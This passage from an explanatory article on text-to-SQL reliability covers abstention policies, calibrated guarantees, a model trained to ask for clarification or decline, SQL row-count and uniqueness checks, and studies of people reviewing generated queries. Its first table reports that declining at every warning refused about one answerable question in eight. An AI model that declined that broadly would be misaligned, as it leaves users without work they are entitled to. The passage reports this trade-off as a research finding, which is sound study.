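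The system can stop at every warning, or it can first ask a second model whether the table in question is relevant. The results for choosing tables on BIRD show the trade-off:

| Policy | Questions for which it chose tables | Choices that were exactly right | Needless refusals, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |
| Decline if the second model confirms the warning | 87% | 90.8% | 2.2% |
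| Decline at every warning | 68% | 98.9% | 12.8% |

Stopping at every warning removed nearly all the wrong choices, but it also meant refusing about one question in eight that the model would have got right.

These figures measure only the choice of tables, not the query written afterwards. When people answered the system's questions instead of letting it decline, the lists of tables and columns were about 96% right, but only 65% of the final queries were correct. That is close to what the same models achieved with perfect lists. Abstaining at this step cannot catch a join that duplicates orders, because the right tables are already on the list.

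Agreement between attempts is a simpler signal. One method in *TrustSQL* (2024) generates five queries and answers only if all five agree. As with voting, all five can make the same mistake.

Some systems come with a statistical guarantee, for example that at most 10% of all questions will receive a wrong answer. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested such a guarantee on 508 Spider questions. The system wrote 50 queries per question and declined to answer if too small a share of them returned the most common result. The threshold came from a sample of questions with known outcomes.

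Two SQL experts judged the answers and found that the true figures were 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. Coincidental matches and faulty references had distorted the sample's labels, because the labels came from comparing results with a reference on a single database. A company that calibrates its own system this way needs correct answers that someone has checked, and future questions that resemble the sample.

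### Training a model to ask or decline

Many wrong answers come from questions that the system should not have answered yet. In *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to recognize such questions. They started with clear business questions, then made some ambiguous by replacing a specific region and date with "northern province" and "recently", and made others unanswerable by deleting a needed column from the schema. They trained the model on about 20,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct SQL, suitable requests for clarification and suitable refusals.

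About half of the 1,262 test items call for SQL, and the rest call for a question or a refusal. The table shows how often three models responded correctly to the items that don't call for SQL.

| Situation | Right response | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question is vague | Ask what it means | 6% | 16% | 95% |
| A measure requires a detail that the user left out | Ask for the detail | 48% | 18% | 92% |
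| The schema lacks a needed column | Decline | 14% | 19% | 93% |
| Nobody has defined the measure | Decline | 70% | 88% | 92% |

The trained model also got 91% of the standard SQL questions right, so it did not score well merely by declining to answer. But the test items came from the same process as the training examples, and a model trained on one company's conventions may not recognize an unclear question at another. The results for GPT-5 and Claude are more informative. Both usually wrote a query when they should have asked what a vague question meant.

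### Three cheap tests on the data

An agent or analyst can test a query for duplicated and missing rows with a few lines of SQL. Counting rows before and after a join is the quickest test:

```sql
SELECT
    (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders) AS orders_before,
    COUNT(*) AS rows_after,
    COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS orders_after
FROM orders AS o
JOIN shipments AS s
    ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
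```

For the shop, this returns 3, 4 and 3. The join produced four rows from three orders, so it duplicated at least one order. The third count is needed because a dropped order can hide a duplicated one. If the shop had a fourth order that had not shipped, the query would return 4, 4 and 3. The first two counts would match, but the third would be lower because the join dropped the unshipped order. Dropping it is correct if the question is about shipped orders and an error if it is about all orders.

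Testing whether a key is unique shows the danger before anyone writes the join:

```sql
SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS copies
FROM shipments
GROUP BY order_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The test returns order 101 with two copies, so a join to this table on order_id can duplicate orders. An empty result would mean the join is safe today, though a later split delivery could change that. The same test on the orders table would catch an order that someone entered twice under the same number.

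Reconciliation compares the result with a total from an independent source. If the shop's accounts show 230 for shipped orders, a result of 330 is wrong. Of the three tests, only reconciliation can expose a misunderstood business rule. If the accounts show 180 because the owner excludes samples, a query that returns 230 will fail even though its joins are correct.

| Test | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
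|---|---|---|
| Row counts before and after a join | Duplicated or dropped rows | Wrong columns, wrong filters, wrong definitions |
| Uniqueness of the key | Joins that could duplicate rows, and repeated records | Dropped rows, and anything unrelated to the key |
| Reconciliation with a known total | Any error that changes the total | Errors that cancel out, and amounts credited to the wrong customer |

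Reconciling a query's result with a total won't reveal a faulty join if the total comes from the same join. Many questions also have no known total.

Gong and colleagues measured how well other automatic tests detect wrong queries on BIRD. For queries from the MAC-SQL system, a warning about a filter that matches no rows was right 76% of the time but caught only 8% of the wrong queries. A warning about an invalid join condition was right 93% of the time and caught 2%. A combination of 14 such signals, some from the database and some from a model, caught 45% of the wrong queries, but more than a third of its warnings were false. The researchers judged queries against BIRD's original reference queries, so some warnings counted as false may have been justified.

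### Can people who don't read SQL spot a wrong query?

An explanation in words may not reveal a query's mistake. *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024) describes a system that explains a query's result and uses the explanation to check the query. For one question, it gave the same explanation for a query with the right join condition and one with the wrong condition, so the wrong one passed.

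Accurate explanations are not always enough either. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals written explanations of eight data analyses that an AI model had done in Python. The researchers had made sure the explanations were faithful. The participants knew the AI often made mistakes, and the best three earned a bonus. Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently, and all ten participants missed some of the serious ones.

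Participants noticed faulty logic more often than omissions. Most overlooked that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored holidays, even though they worked in the field. A missing filter would be hard to spot for the same reason. Breaking the explanation into steps helped people notice one simple flaw, that the AI had tested a single price instead of a range. Eight of the nine people who read the steps noticed it, compared with five of the ten who read ordinary paragraphs.

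*SQLucid* (2024) reports better results with a tool that explains each step of a query, highlights the matching data, shows intermediate results and lets users correct a step in plain English. Thirty people used it and two earlier tools on Spider questions. SQLucid's first query was right in 48% of tasks. After people checked and corrected its queries, 85% of those they considered finished were right, compared with 56% and 67% for the earlier tools. People who knew no SQL completed an average of 5.4 of eight tasks correctly, almost as many as the experts' 5.9.

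The written explanations may account for most of the tool's benefit. In a follow-up with eight people, a version with only these explanations reached 81.6%, against 84.3% for the full tool, though the group was too small to measure the difference well. Spider's databases are small, and its questions concern concrete things such as names and counts. A reader can check "keep singers from France" more easily than a choice of statistical model, which probably explains much of the contrast with Virk and Liu's results.

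People who didn't know SQL also did well when they were given a narrower task. In a study by Chen and colleagues, ten undergraduates who had never used SQL judged whether a table or column was relevant to a question. With their help, the system chose the right tables 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.3% with help from students who knew SQL. On the hardest questions, the beginners' accuracy on columns fell to 89%, partly because of abbreviated names such as "T-BIL" for total bilirubin.

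People who know SQL can still miss errors when they review a generated query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL 12 BIRD tasks each. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a tool based on GPT-4o and could read and edit its SQL. The tool users were 31% faster per query but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the others. With so few people, the accuracy gap could be due to chance. Most of the wrong answers were silent errors, and positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer.

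An earlier study, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), had similar results. It compared editing the SQL directly with three aids for finding and fixing errors, among 26 people with varied experience. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, none of the aids made people significantly faster or more accurate overall, although the less experienced participants found step-by-step explanations more useful.
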